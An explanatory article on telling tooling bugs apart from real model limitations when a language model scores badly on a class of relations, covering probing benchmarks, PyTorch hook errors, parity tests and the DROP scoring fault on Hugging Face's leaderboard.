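# Tooling Bug or Model Limitation? How to Tell When a Language Model Fails on a Class of Relations

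## What it means for a model to fail on a class of relations

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. Because its training text contains many facts, it can complete many factual sentences correctly. Researchers studying which facts a model can produce usually sort them by relation. A *relation* is a type of link between a subject and an object, such as "capital of", "chief executive of" or "mother of". A *fact* consists of one subject, one relation and one object, such as "Miles Davis", "plays the instrument" and "trumpet". A *class of relations*, or knowledge family, is a set of relations that share a feature and that researchers judge together, such as all the relations that link people to their relatives.

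In tests of this kind, the model often scores badly on a relation or a whole class of relations. The model may lack the facts, or the low score may be an *artefact*, a result caused by the experiment rather than the model. Some artefacts come from tooling bugs, which are mistakes in the code around the model. Others come from a flawed experimental design that the code implements correctly.

### From "Miles Davis" to "trumpet"

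*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) studies how models get from a subject to an object. In its Miles Davis example, a researcher gives a model the words "Miles Davis plays the" and looks at what comes next.

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, but a rare surname may take three or four.

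Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates the vectors using the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. An *activation* is the vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer. According to Hernandez and colleagues, the earlier layers add stored information about Davis to the activation at "Davis", such as that he played the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois. The model then has to select the item that completes the sentence and write it into the activation at the last token, "the".

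The model uses that last activation to compute a probability for every token on its list. These are the *next-token probabilities*. If "trumpet" has the highest probability, the model has completed the fact.

### A relation test from start to finish

Many later tests follow the pattern of *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). Its benchmark, LAMA, turns facts into sentences with a blank and counts how often the model's top-ranked word is correct. The models in these early studies are long out of date, but the testing steps have changed little, and a fault at any step can make a model appear to lack a fact it could have produced.

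The researcher collects a list of facts, each pairing a subject with an object. For "plays the instrument", Hernandez and colleagues had 513 people and only six instruments. Their list records one object per subject, although some subjects have several correct ones. If a musician plays both piano and guitar and the list has only "piano", a model that answers "guitar" is correct but is marked wrong.

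**Prompt template.** A template such as "[s] plays the" turns each pair into a question by replacing [s] with the subject's name. "Miles Davis plays the" could also continue with "role of" or "opening number", which are grammatical but don't name an instrument. Putting several completed examples before the question makes this less likely. Petroni and colleagues found that changing the template raised or lowered the same model's scores on some relations, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on the factual knowledge a model contains.

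Many tokenisers have one token for "trumpet" at the start of a text and a different one for "trumpet" after a space. If the test code looks up the first and the model predicts the second, every fact in the relation fails.

Researchers often run a model using a library's reimplementation instead of the original code. A wrong setting there can shift all the probabilities slightly, so that right answers with a narrow lead drop to second place and count as failures, while those with a wide lead stay first.

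A *hook* is code that a researcher attaches to part of a model to read or change activations as the model runs. Researchers don't need hooks for plain question-and-answer tests, but they do need them to study where the model finds "trumpet". If they read the activation at "Miles" when the information is at "Davis", they will find nothing.

**Decoding** turns probabilities into text, either by always taking the most likely token or by sampling in proportion to the probabilities. It also limits the length of the output, so a chat model that begins "Miles Davis was an American musician who" may be cut off before it names the instrument.

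The scoring code compares the model's output with the expected object. In one example from Petroni and colleagues, the prompt was "English bulldog is a subclass of" and the expected answer was "dog". The model ranked "dogs" first and "dog" third, so it got no credit. The scoring method can also greatly change how much accuracy varies with a prompt's wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave the model Gemma-2 the same multiple-choice science questions in 12 wordings. When they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.005.

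The researcher averages the scores within each relation and often then averages across several relations. If a model scores 90% on three relations in a class and a bug holds the fourth at zero, the class average is 67.5%, which makes the model look weaker on the whole class than it is.

### Four explanations of a low score

Those faults are either errors in the code or unsuitable test design. If neither is present, the cause lies in the model, which may have failed to encode the fact or to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) draws this distinction. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the training text. It *recalls* the fact if it can also produce it when asked in different words or from the other direction. In the paper's example, a model can name the club where the band Oasis first played but cannot name the band when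 given the club. Each of the four explanations predicts different findings when a researcher examines more than the score.

| Explanation | What else the researcher should see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | The result changes when the same prompts run through the original model code without hooks, or the raw outputs contain right answers that the scorer rejected | Repair the code and run the test again |
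| Unsuitable test design | The code works as written, but the score rises with a clearer template, a different answer format or a fairer scoring rule | Redesign the test |
| Fact stored but not recalled | The score stays low across sensible wordings, yet the model completes the fact inside a passage like its training text | Further training after the main training run, or letting the model reason before it answers |
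| Fact not stored | The model fails even with such a passage in front of it | More training data on the subject, or a larger model |

A score alone doesn't show why a model failed. If a model gets none of 100 "mother of" questions right, the scorer may be rejecting every answer, or the model may never have read about anyone's mother. Intermediate scores are no easier to interpret, because several causes can apply at once. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, correctly completed about 238 of the 513 facts about which instrument a musician plays in Hernandez and colleagues' test. The remaining 275 or so could include musicians absent from its training data, facts it had stored but could not retrieve, and correct answers that named a musician's second instrument, which the test did not list.

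Petroni and colleagues found that even when their best model was wrong, it generally named an object of the right type, such as the wrong city for a birthplace. A model that guessed among six instruments would be right about one time in six. A score of exactly zero on that relation would therefore more likely come from a fault in the code or the template than from a gap in the model's knowledge, and a researcher can usually identify the cause by reading twenty raw outputs.

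The line between a badly designed test and poor recall is partly a matter of definition. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) deals with grammar rather than facts, but the problem is the same. According to the paper, a model that fails when a prompt asks it about language may still have the relevant information in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, but be unable to use it to answer the question. Whether that makes the question unfair or the model weak depends on the claim at stake. The question is at fault if the claim is about whether the model has the information, but the failure counts against the model if the claim is about whether users will get a right answer, provided they would ask in that way.

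### Why a failure is harder to interpret than a success

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. If the predicted result does not appear, then the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone does not show which. In a relation test, the hypothesis is that the model can recall these facts, and the assumptions are that every other step in the chain works. A failed test counts against the model only if those other steps did work.

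Two episodes from astronomy, both in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, show that no general rule settles what to blame for a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. Similarly, a researcher who blames the code for every low score will sometimes miss a real limitation of the model.

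A success leaves less doubt about the chain than a failure does. If the output is "trumpet" and the scorer accepts it, then the template, the tokeniser, the model code and the rest all worked for that fact. Broken code rarely produces the right answer by accident, and almost never does so for hundreds of subjects with different answers.

Suppose each of the eight steps has a 0.97 probability (an invented figure) of being sound for a given relation, independently of the others. The probability that all eight are sound is then 0.97⁸, or about 0.78. The largest part of LAMA has 41 relations, so on these assumptions about nine of them would have a fault somewhere. Those nine would tend to score lowest, which is where people look for limitations. Real faults are also not independent. The answers to relations about people, for example, are mostly long names of several tokens, so a bug in handling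 long answers would affect all of those relations at once, even if the model knew the answers. The result would look just like a model that cannot deal with family relations.

Psychologists similarly distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a subject does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the distinction with a student who knows the material but fails out of nerves and another who passes by cheating. They complain that people who study language models worry a lot about the cheat and very little about the nervous student. They call the neglected error "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing capacity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that prompt format, tokenisation, context length and output limits can lower performance.

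Researchers usually guard against tooling bugs with a *positive control*, a case they already know works, which they run through the same code to show that it can detect success. Before reporting that a model fails on "mother of", one could test a few dozen facts that the model has reliably completed elsewhere. If those fail too, the low score is not evidence about the model. If they pass, they show only that the code works for the steps they used. Capitals with one-token names, for example, don't test how the code handles long personal names, so a good control resembles the failing relation as closely as possible.

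### How a success can mislead

Success is usually easy to interpret, and the main exception is when a model could have succeeded by guessing. A *baseline* is the score one can reach without the knowledge under test, for instance by always giving the same answer. Petroni and colleagues computed a baseline for the 41 relations by always giving each relation's most frequent object, which scored 22.0%. BERT-large, a 2018 model that fills in blanked-out words, scored 32.3%, the best result among the models they tested.

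On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", BERT-large scored 74.5%, while a baseline that always gives the same answer for a given relation scored 1.8%. This is strong evidence that the model had stored facts. On many-to-many relations such as "shares border with", the model scored 24.3% and the baseline 22.0%, so the model's score is weak evidence that it knew about a quarter of those facts.

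Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that some of these lists are lopsided. In the "continent" relation, 72% of the answers are Antarctica, and in "native language", 60% are French. A simple word-matching classifier, without a language model, got 62% on "manufacturer", largely because product names such as BMW M Coupe contain the maker's name. They also trained prompts on a network with random parameters, which could hold no facts, and still got some correct answers. A score from prompts trained this way is therefore not a safe lower bound on what the model has stored.

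A model can produce an answer from the template alone, without a subject. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) reports that BERT put as much as 90% of its probability on "Christian" when given the template "… is affiliated with the … religion" with a meaningless token in place of the person. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) found that, in more than half of the relations, predictions made without a subject correlated above 0.6 with predictions made with one.

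Scoring can create false successes too. The LLaMA tokeniser splits a year into digits, and every presidential birth year in Hernandez and colleagues' list begins with 1. Under *first-token scoring*, which counts an answer as right if its first token matches, any year from 1000 to 1999 would pass. They left the birth-year relation out for LLaMA.

### What a false "the model cannot" costs

Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that mistaken reports of failure do more harm than they seem to. Researchers spend time on problems that do not exist. People who see a system work every day stop trusting critics who say it cannot, even when those critics warn of real harms. And a field that understates what its systems can do will prepare badly for what more capable systems may do.

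People also keep citing old failures after better models have replaced the ones that failed. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%. Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state which kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. There is no matching rule for successes, because researchers tend to retest those on each new generation of models but seldom retest failures.

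METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes a procedure in its *autonomy evals guide* for correcting "spurious" failures, meaning those that a small fix would remove. Safety evaluators will underestimate a model if they miss some of these failures, and overestimate it if they dismiss real failures as spurious.

A researcher who misdiagnoses a single failing relation may try the wrong fix. If the scorer rejects correct answers, a larger training set will not raise the score. If the model has stored the facts but cannot retrieve them, more text about the same people may not help much either, and Calderon and colleagues recommend working on recall instead.

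## Hooks that read or change the wrong activations

A hook that reads the wrong vector still returns numbers of a plausible size, and the program keeps running. The model can then appear to fail on a whole relation because the hook was in the wrong place.

Most open language models run on PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, in which a model consists of nested parts called *modules*. Each layer is a module that contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP module, which processes each token's vector separately. PyTorch's documentation describes a forward hook as a function that runs just after a module computes its output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output in the rest of the computation. PyTorch always wraps a module's inputs in a container before passing them to the hook, but it passes the output in whatever form the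 module returned. The hook's author therefore has to know that form, which the library's developers can change.

### When `output[0]` changed its meaning

Hugging Face's Transformers is a library for running open models. In its Llama and Qwen models, each layer used to return a *tuple*, a fixed sequence of Python objects. The first object was a *tensor*, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, which held the layer's activations. Since version 4.54, these layers have returned only the tensor. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, which study a model's internal workings. The paper doesn't name the experiments, so the number of published results affected is unknown.

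Hugging Face's *release notes* (2025) date version 4.54.0 to 25 July 2025. A longer copy of the notes, Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, lists under "Refactors" a clean-up of how models handle their outputs. A researcher scanning for breaking changes could easily miss it there.

Many hooks began by taking `output[0]`. When `output` is a tuple, this returns its first item, which was the whole tensor. When `output` is itself a tensor, it returns only the first prompt's activations, because the first dimension indexes prompts. For example, a batch of 8 prompts, each 12 tokens long, in a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers produces a tensor of shape (8, 12, 4096). The table shows what some common ways of selecting the last token return.

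| Code in the hook | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | (8, 12, 4096): every token of all eight prompts | (12, 4096): every token of the first prompt |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | (8, 4096): the last token of each prompt | An error, because the slice has only two dimensions |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | (8, 4096): the last token of each prompt | (12): the last of the 4,096 numbers at each token of the first prompt |
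| `output[0][..., -1, :]` | (8, 4096): the last token of each prompt | (4096): the last token of the first prompt |

Only the version with three explicit indices stops the program. The others still select something, and PyTorch's rules for combining tensors of different shapes often prevent the mistake from causing an error. If the code stores the result in eight rows of a table, PyTorch copies the single vector of 4,096 numbers into all eight. A hook that sets `output[0][:, -1]` to zero to test whether the last token matters used to erase 32,768 numbers and now erases 12. The model answers almost as before, so the researcher concludes that the last token's activation at that layer is unimportant.

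A hook bug can lower accuracy much more on one relation than on another. Suppose an experiment stores each prompt's last-token activation and copies it into a second run, where it fully determines the answer. With the code in the table's last row, all eight prompts in a batch receive the first prompt's activation. For "mother of", where each subject has a different answer, only the first prompt is answered correctly, so accuracy is 12.5%. For the "continent" relation in LAMA, Zhong, Friedman and Chen found that 72% of the answers are Antarctica. Two facts drawn at random therefore both have that answer with a probability of about 0.72², or 0.52, and the expected accuracy is at least (1 + 7 × 0.52) / 8, or 58%. A researcher who saw this gap might well mistake it for a model limitation on family relations.

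The same code picks the right vector when the batch size is one, so a researcher who debugs on a single prompt will find nothing wrong. Running the failing relation both in batches of eight and one prompt at a time reveals the fault in a few minutes.

A module that still returns a tuple, the old form, usually causes a crash instead. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* describes a design in which the model passes each layer's return value straight to the next layer. Bhavani (2026) repaired a custom Llama layer from NVIDIA that still returned a tuple. The model had crashed when it called a tensor operation on that tuple. Bhavani gives 4.57 as the first incompatible version, while Dumas gives 4.54.

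A line that states the expected shape also turns the silent fault into a crash. One hook posted on PyTorch's forum, in *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?*, starts by unpacking the shape of `output[0]` into batch size, sequence length and vector size. That line would fail immediately if `output[0]` were a slice with only two dimensions.

### Other faults in the hook's own code

PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* lets a forward hook return either nothing or a modified output. If the hook edits a copy of the activations and returns nothing, the model continues with the original. Whether the code edits a copy can depend on how many tokens are in the subject's name. In PyTorch, `h[:, 4]` is a view of the original tensor, so adding a vector to it in place changes the model's activations, but `h[:, [4, 5, 6]]` is a new tensor. Code that selects the subject's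 activations and then adds a vector to the selection in place works for a one-token subject if it uses the first form, but does nothing for a three-token subject if it uses the second. Edits would then seem to have no effect on the model for people with long names.

Editing a module's input inside a forward hook has no effect on that module, because the hook is called after the module has run, according to PyTorch's documentation.

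The reverse mistake is to save an activation without copying it. If the code later edits the same tensor in place, the saved "before" value changes too, and comparing the two shows no difference. The guide for NNsight, a library for reading and editing model activations, tells users to copy the tensor before modifying it.

A forward hook also stays attached until someone removes it. Suppose a script tests ten relations and attaches an editing hook for each without removing the previous one. By the tenth relation, the model is running with ten edits. The later relations score worse, so if the script runs them in alphabetical order, "capital of" does well and "mother of" does badly. An error partway through a run can also leave a hook attached, because the program may never reach the line that removes it. Running the relations in reverse order is a quick way to check for this problem. On a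 compiled model, even removing a hook may not undo its effect. According to AWS Neuron's *Tensor Capture Design*, which covers Amazon's software for its AI chips, hooks that a user attaches before the warm-up run become part of the compiled model.

The order of hooks matters within a single run too. PyTorch runs a global hook, which applies to every module, before the hooks attached to particular modules. If a global hook records a module's activations and a hook on that module edits them, the record contains the values from before the edit. The researcher may think the edit failed when it worked.

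Sometimes the hook is on the wrong module. A user on Hugging Face's forum, in *GPT2*, wanted the output of the 20th of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers and attached a hook to the last step of the MLP inside that layer. A GPT-2 layer adds the MLP's result to a running total, so the hook captured only that result instead of the total. Both are tensors of the same shape, so a shape check would not have caught the error. The user noticed the problem only by comparing the hook's values with the ones the library reported for the layer. It is easy to pick the wrong entry for this comparison, because the library's list has 25 entries for 24 layers, starting with the embeddings, the vectors that the tokens have before the first layer.

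#### Positions that move

A hook that reads or edits the activations at one token needs that token's position. Many models expect a special start token at the beginning of each text, but only some tokenisers add it. If each word in "Miles Davis plays the" is one token, "Davis" is at position 1, counting from 0, without a start token and at position 2 with one. A researcher who forgets to count the start token will therefore read the activations at "Miles" instead of "Davis".

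The effect of placing a hook one token too early depends on the subject. In "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart", the hook lands on "Amadeus", by which point the model has probably identified the composer. In a prompt that begins with "France", it lands on the start token, where the activation contains nothing about France because the model reads from left to right. This bug therefore causes failures on short names while long ones still work.

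Templates that put the name in different positions cause a similar problem. If the text begins with a start token and the code always reads position 2, it reads "Davis" in "Miles Davis plays the" but "mother" in "The mother of Miles Davis is". Every fact in the second relation then fails, regardless of whether the model knows it.

When prompts of different lengths run in one batch, the tokeniser adds *padding*, meaningless tokens that make them all equally long. If the padding goes on the right, the last position in a short prompt is a padding token. If it goes on the left, the last position is correct, but every position counted from the start is off by the number of padding tokens. With a fixed template, a relation about countries whose names are all one token long needs no padding. People's names may take two to six tokens, so most prompts in a relation about relatives need some, and a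 padding mistake would distort the results for relatives but not for countries.

#### Generating more than one token

A model that writes a long answer normally keeps a *cache* of attention results to speed up later steps. The first pass processes the whole prompt, so for the batch above each layer outputs a tensor of shape (8, 12, 4096). Every later pass processes only the newest token, so each layer outputs a tensor of shape (8, 1, 4096). Position indices restart with each pass, so a hook that edits position −1 edits the activation of the prompt's last token in the first pass and of the newest token in every later pass. In NNsight, edits apply to every generation step unless the user selects particular steps.

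If "Paris" is one token, the model has chosen it by the end of the first pass, and the repeated edits come too late to matter. If a mother's name takes four tokens, the hook interferes again before the second, third and fourth. The output may start correctly and then turn into nonsense. Someone reading the output can spot this useful sign of the bug, but a summary score would show only that "capital of" passed and "mother of" failed. The usual fix is to apply the edit only during the first pass.

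### Tests for a hook

Detecting these faults doesn't require knowing the right answers, so the tests can come early in a diagnosis, before any debate about what the model knows. The tests compare the model with hooks against a *reference run*, which sends the same prompts through the original model code without hooks.

The simplest test is to have the hook write back the values it reads, while keeping all the experiment's code for finding the position and writing the result. The output should match a reference run without the hook. Some GPU operations give slightly different results each time, so it helps to do the reference run twice first. If those two runs agree exactly, the run with the hook should match them exactly too. If it doesn't, the hook has returned the wrong form of object or altered something by accident.

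This test can also expose a hook left over from an earlier run, but only if the reference output comes from a freshly loaded model. If it came from the old model object, the leftover hook would affect both runs and their outputs would agree. PyTorch's documentation shows this check on a small module whose hooks were removed correctly. The module's first output was −0.5059 with no hooks, −1.0980 with two, and −0.5059 again after they were removed.

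A hook that does nothing passes the same test, as does one that writes back the right values in the wrong place. The researcher therefore also needs to make a drastic change, such as replacing the chosen activation with zeros, and check where the output changes. With the 4.54 fault, zeroing `output[0]` changes the probabilities for the first prompt and leaves the other seven unchanged. If the hook edits a copy and never returns it, nothing changes for any prompt.

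The drastic change can also reveal which position the hook edited. In a model that reads from left to right, a change at position 5 cannot affect positions 0 to 4, so the edited position is the first one where the next-token probabilities differ from the reference run. If that position holds "mother" and the experiment was meant to edit "Davis", the hook is editing the wrong position. Printing the token at the chosen position for twenty facts from each relation catches most such errors sooner.

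Hooks that only read activations do not change the output, so they require a different check. One can compare the recorded activations with those the library reports, as the forum user did, or run the same prompt alone and then as the fifth in a batch of eight. The prompt's activations should be the same in both runs, apart from rounding. Counting how often the hook ran is also useful. According to Hugging Face's documentation, if someone builds a model by hand with a replacement for a standard layer, the library's own recording hooks never run on the replacement until they update a setting.

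#### What nnterp checks when a model loads

Dumas built some of these tests into nnterp, a small layer of code on top of NNsight that gives the parts of different models the same names. Its command for a layer's output always returns the tensor, whether or not the model wraps it in a tuple. When a user loads a model, nnterp checks that:

- each module's output has the expected shape, which for a layer is batch size by sequence length by vector size;
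- the attention probabilities, which are the weights that a token gives to itself and to earlier tokens, sum to 1;
- an intervention on the activations changes the model's output;
- skipping a layer preserves causality, so that a change cannot reach computations that came before it.

Dumas reports that the checks caught the Transformers change on the day of its release. The shape check probably caught it, since `output[0]` had lost a dimension.

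Dumas calls these sanity checks, not formal guarantees. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* adds that the attention check runs only if the user asks for attention probabilities, and that a model may transform those probabilities again after the hook reads them. The library also cannot check whether a hook is on the token the experiment is supposed to edit. A hook on "mother" instead of "Davis" has the right shape and changes the output, so it passes every check.

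A passing result holds only for the versions tested. nnterp warns users if it hasn't been tested with their versions of NNsight and Transformers. Users will probably see this warning often, since Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0 of Transformers on 29 October 2026, a little over a year after 4.54.

### When the model itself is a copy

Hugging Face's code varies between models, so some libraries rewrite each model in a uniform style. Hooks then work the same way on every model, but a rewritten model may compute something slightly different from the original. TransformerLens took this approach with its HookedTransformer class. Its maintainers deprecated that class in version 3 and recommend TransformerBridge instead.

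The two classes give different activations by design. According to TransformerLens, the new class matches Hugging Face's activations by default, while the old one "folds LayerNorm and centers weights". Folding merges the parameters of a normalisation step into the next step. Centring subtracts averages from some of the weights. These changes alter the intermediate activations but not the final probabilities, apart from rounding. Suppose a researcher trained a classifier on activations for 30 relations with the old class, then upgraded to the new class and added the family relations. The classifier could fail on the family relations simply because their activations came from the new class.

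Accidental differences are harder to find. A *parity test* runs two implementations of the same model on identical inputs and compares their outputs, usually the *logits*, which are the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. The test measures the largest absolute difference between corresponding logits. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* explains what to do when this difference is too large.

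The guide first removes harmless differences between the two models. Both should use 32-bit numbers and the "eager" version of attention, since faster versions do the calculations in a different order and can hide mistakes. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, has to be off. Optional weight changes, such as folding, should be off for the first pass. The first prompt should be a single token, followed by prompts of five to ten tokens and then longer ones.

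The researcher then compares the two models from start to finish, beginning with the embeddings, then each layer's normalised input, attention vectors, attention output, MLP output and final output, and finally the logits. The first stage at which the models disagree contains the bug, or at least the first bug. Later stages will probably disagree too, but only because they receive bad input. Hugging Face's code returns the embeddings and each layer's output directly, and the researcher has to attach hooks to get the rest. Hugging Face's *Model debugging toolboxes* describes a tool that automates much of this by saving part of every module's input and output to a file.

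#### The usual causes

The guide lists recurring bugs from most to least common, starting with a wrong setting for position encoding. Attention compares a *query* vector at one token with *key* vectors at that token and earlier ones, then mixes the *value* vectors of the tokens that match best. Many models mark positions by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. For pair *j* in a vector of length *d*, the angle is the token's position multiplied by *base*^(−2*j*/*d*), where *base* is a constant specific to the model.

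Suppose a model needs a base of 500,000 and the copy uses 10,000. With *d* = 128 and *j* = 32, the correct angle is about 0.0014 radians per token, but the copy uses 0.01. For tokens five apart, the copy's angle is 0.05 instead of 0.007, which is a small error. For tokens 200 apart, it is 2 instead of 0.28, and the two vectors no longer line up as they did in training. With this bug, the model could still succeed on a relation with short prompts but fail on one that needs several long examples before the question.

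Attention has many parallel units called *heads*, and in many models several query heads share one set of keys and values. If the copy assumes the wrong number of shared sets, it pairs queries with the wrong keys. Its attention output then differs from the original's, even though the queries, keys and values all match.

After those two, the guide lists a missing scaling of the embeddings, which Gemma models need, a missing offset in the final normalisation, and missing *soft caps*. A soft cap replaces a score *x* with *c* × tanh(*x*/*c*), which keeps it between −*c* and *c*. Suppose the cap on the logits is 30 and the two best answers have raw scores of 40 and 35. With the cap, the scores become about 26.1 and 24.7, and the first answer is about four times as likely as the second. Without it, the first is about 148 times as likely. The order stays the same, so leaving out the cap would not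 affect a test that checks only the top answer, but it could greatly change the result of a test that uses probabilities. Some models also cap the scores inside attention. Leaving out that cap changes the attention weights, which can change the top answer too.

#### One search, worked through

Here is how the search might go for a model with 32 layers and no soft caps. The figures are invented and give the largest difference at each stage.

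| Stage | One-token prompt | Eight-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0 | 0 |
| First layer: normalised input | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| First layer: queries, keys and values | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| First layer: attention output | 0.000001 | 0.04 |
| First layer: final output | 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| Logits | 0.00002 | 0.3 |

With eight tokens, the first large difference is in the first layer's attention output. The layer's queries, keys and values match, so the copy combines them incorrectly. The remaining candidates are the two most common causes, position encoding and grouping.

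The one-token prompt distinguishes wrong rotations from wrong grouping. A lone token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 regardless of its query and key. Wrong rotations therefore have no effect on this prompt, although most bugs do show up with a single token, according to the guide. Wrong grouping would still show up because some heads would receive the wrong values. The one-token prompt passed, so position encoding is the more likely cause.

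The researcher can confirm the diagnosis by checking the eight tokens separately. The first should match, since it attends only to itself, and the differences should begin with the second. The researcher then compares the settings and finds a base of 10,000 in the copy and 500,000 in the original. After correcting the base, the researcher repeats the whole comparison, because the first bug could have hidden a second.

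### Rounding error or a bug

Two correct implementations rarely agree to the last digit, because computers round after each operation and adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results. The guide warns against blaming every small difference on rounding, since a bug can cause one too.

It gives figures from experience with the TransformerLens code, though other libraries may need different limits. With 32-bit numbers and eager attention, the largest difference is typically below 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a difference of 10⁻⁴ or more is suspicious. Faster versions of attention can produce rounding differences of up to 5 × 10⁻⁴. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use to save memory, rounding can explain any difference below 10⁻².

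If rounding can move each logit by up to 0.01, it can change the top answer only when that answer leads by less than 0.02. Rounding would not normally reduce accuracy on a relation from 90% to zero.

To settle a doubtful case, the researcher reruns both models with 64-bit numbers. These keep 53 binary digits rather than the 24 of 32-bit numbers, so rounding errors shrink by a factor of about 2²⁹, or 500 million. A wrong base or a missing soft cap is equally wrong in any format. If a difference of 10⁻³ stays about the same, there is a bug, and if it falls to somewhere near 10⁻¹¹, it was rounding. The fall is smaller when model code converts numbers to 32 bits internally, as some does whatever the setting. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 64 gigabytes of memory to store them in 64-bit format, but a smaller model that uses the same code will often do.

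### What a parity test leaves out

TransformerLens first checks that a model's output agrees with Hugging Face's. Separate phases then test whether the hooks run, whether the optional weight changes are correct and whether the model generates sensible text. A model can pass the first phase and fail any of the others. When text generation fails, the guide recommends checking the tokeniser first, including its start token and padding side. A parity test gives both models the same token numbers, so it cannot detect a tokeniser that produced the wrong ones. Two models of the same design can need different tokeniser settings, and the guide advises checking each model's own configuration file.

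The result also applies only to the prompts tested. If they were all short and of equal length, the test doesn't cover padding or long contexts. In the Hugging Face forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user reported that GPT-2 gave different outputs in Transformers 4.41 and 4.42 for a prompt with nine padding tokens before three real ones. A fair parity test for a failing relation uses that relation's prompts, batched as they were in the experiment.

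If Hugging Face's code has a bug and the copy reproduces it, the two will still match, so agreement doesn't prove that the original is right. Comparing them also won't catch bugs in code that runs after the model, such as a scorer that rejects correct answers, or a mistake in the formula that an editing method uses to calculate its changes.

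## Scoring code that rejects right answers

A parity test checks nothing after the logits, so a model can pass it and still score zero because of errors in the scoring code. That code decides where the output ends, cleans up the text and compares it with the expected answer. In late 2023, errors in these steps distorted the results of a public benchmark that Hugging Face had run on more than 2,000 models.

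### How DROP went wrong

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open language models by their benchmark scores. In November 2023 the company added DROP, a benchmark in which a model reads a paragraph and counts, sorts or calculates from it. Dua et al. (2019) reported in *DROP* that the best systems of the time scored 38.4% and human experts 96%. Announcing the change for Hugging Face in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, clefourrier (2023) warned that many models struggled with DROP. Low scores alone were therefore not surprising.

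Hugging Face's analysis, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, reports that the great majority of models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP. Hugging Face plotted these scores against each model's average on the leaderboard's four original benchmarks. Models that did well on those should also have done well on DROP, but only a few did.

A user called binhtang independently found part of the cause. The evaluation code, from the research group EleutherAI, let every model write until the first full stop. Mistral 7B answered the first question correctly with "10", then left a blank line and started a new passage about a basketball team. The prompt contained worked examples, each with a passage, a question and an answer, so a capable model tended to continue the pattern. On 30 November, clefourrier replied that Hugging Face had been investigating for weeks and had found other problems too.

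One of those was in the *normaliser*, the code that puts the output and the expected answer into a common form before comparing them. In Hugging Face's example, the expected answer is "10", and the model's output is "10" followed by two line breaks and "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360".

| Step | Model's output | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces and hyphens | "10", the line breaks and "Passage:" stay together as one piece | 10 |
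| Remove punctuation | The piece loses its colon | 10 |
| Rewrite numbers as decimals | The piece isn't a number, so it doesn't change, but "2011" becomes "2011.0" | 10.0 |
| Remove articles and extra whitespace | 10, passage, 2011.0, census, recorded, population, 1001360.0 | 10.0 |

The output now contains "10" and the expected answer is "10.0", so no words match and F1, DROP's main score, is zero. F1 measures word overlap as 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), where *p* is the share of output words that appear in the expected answer and *r* is the share of expected words that appear in the output.

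Fixing the number step alone would have given this answer an F1 of only 0.25, because one word in seven would have matched (*p* = 1/7, *r* = 1). If the code had stopped the model at the first line break, the output would have been just "10" and would have scored 1, but the fault in the normaliser would have stayed hidden because no line break would have reached it.

### Why every decimal answer failed

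The team behind Zeno, a tool for examining model outputs, found that none of the five models it examined had got any decimal answers right. If a model began writing "12.25", the scoring code stopped it at the decimal point and compared 12 with 12.25. Someone who sorted the results by type of answer could easily have concluded that language models can't do decimal arithmetic.

The Zeno team also found that good models that wrote long outputs scored lower. Hugging Face attributed this to the full stop too, because models that followed the pattern of the examples kept writing until they reached one.

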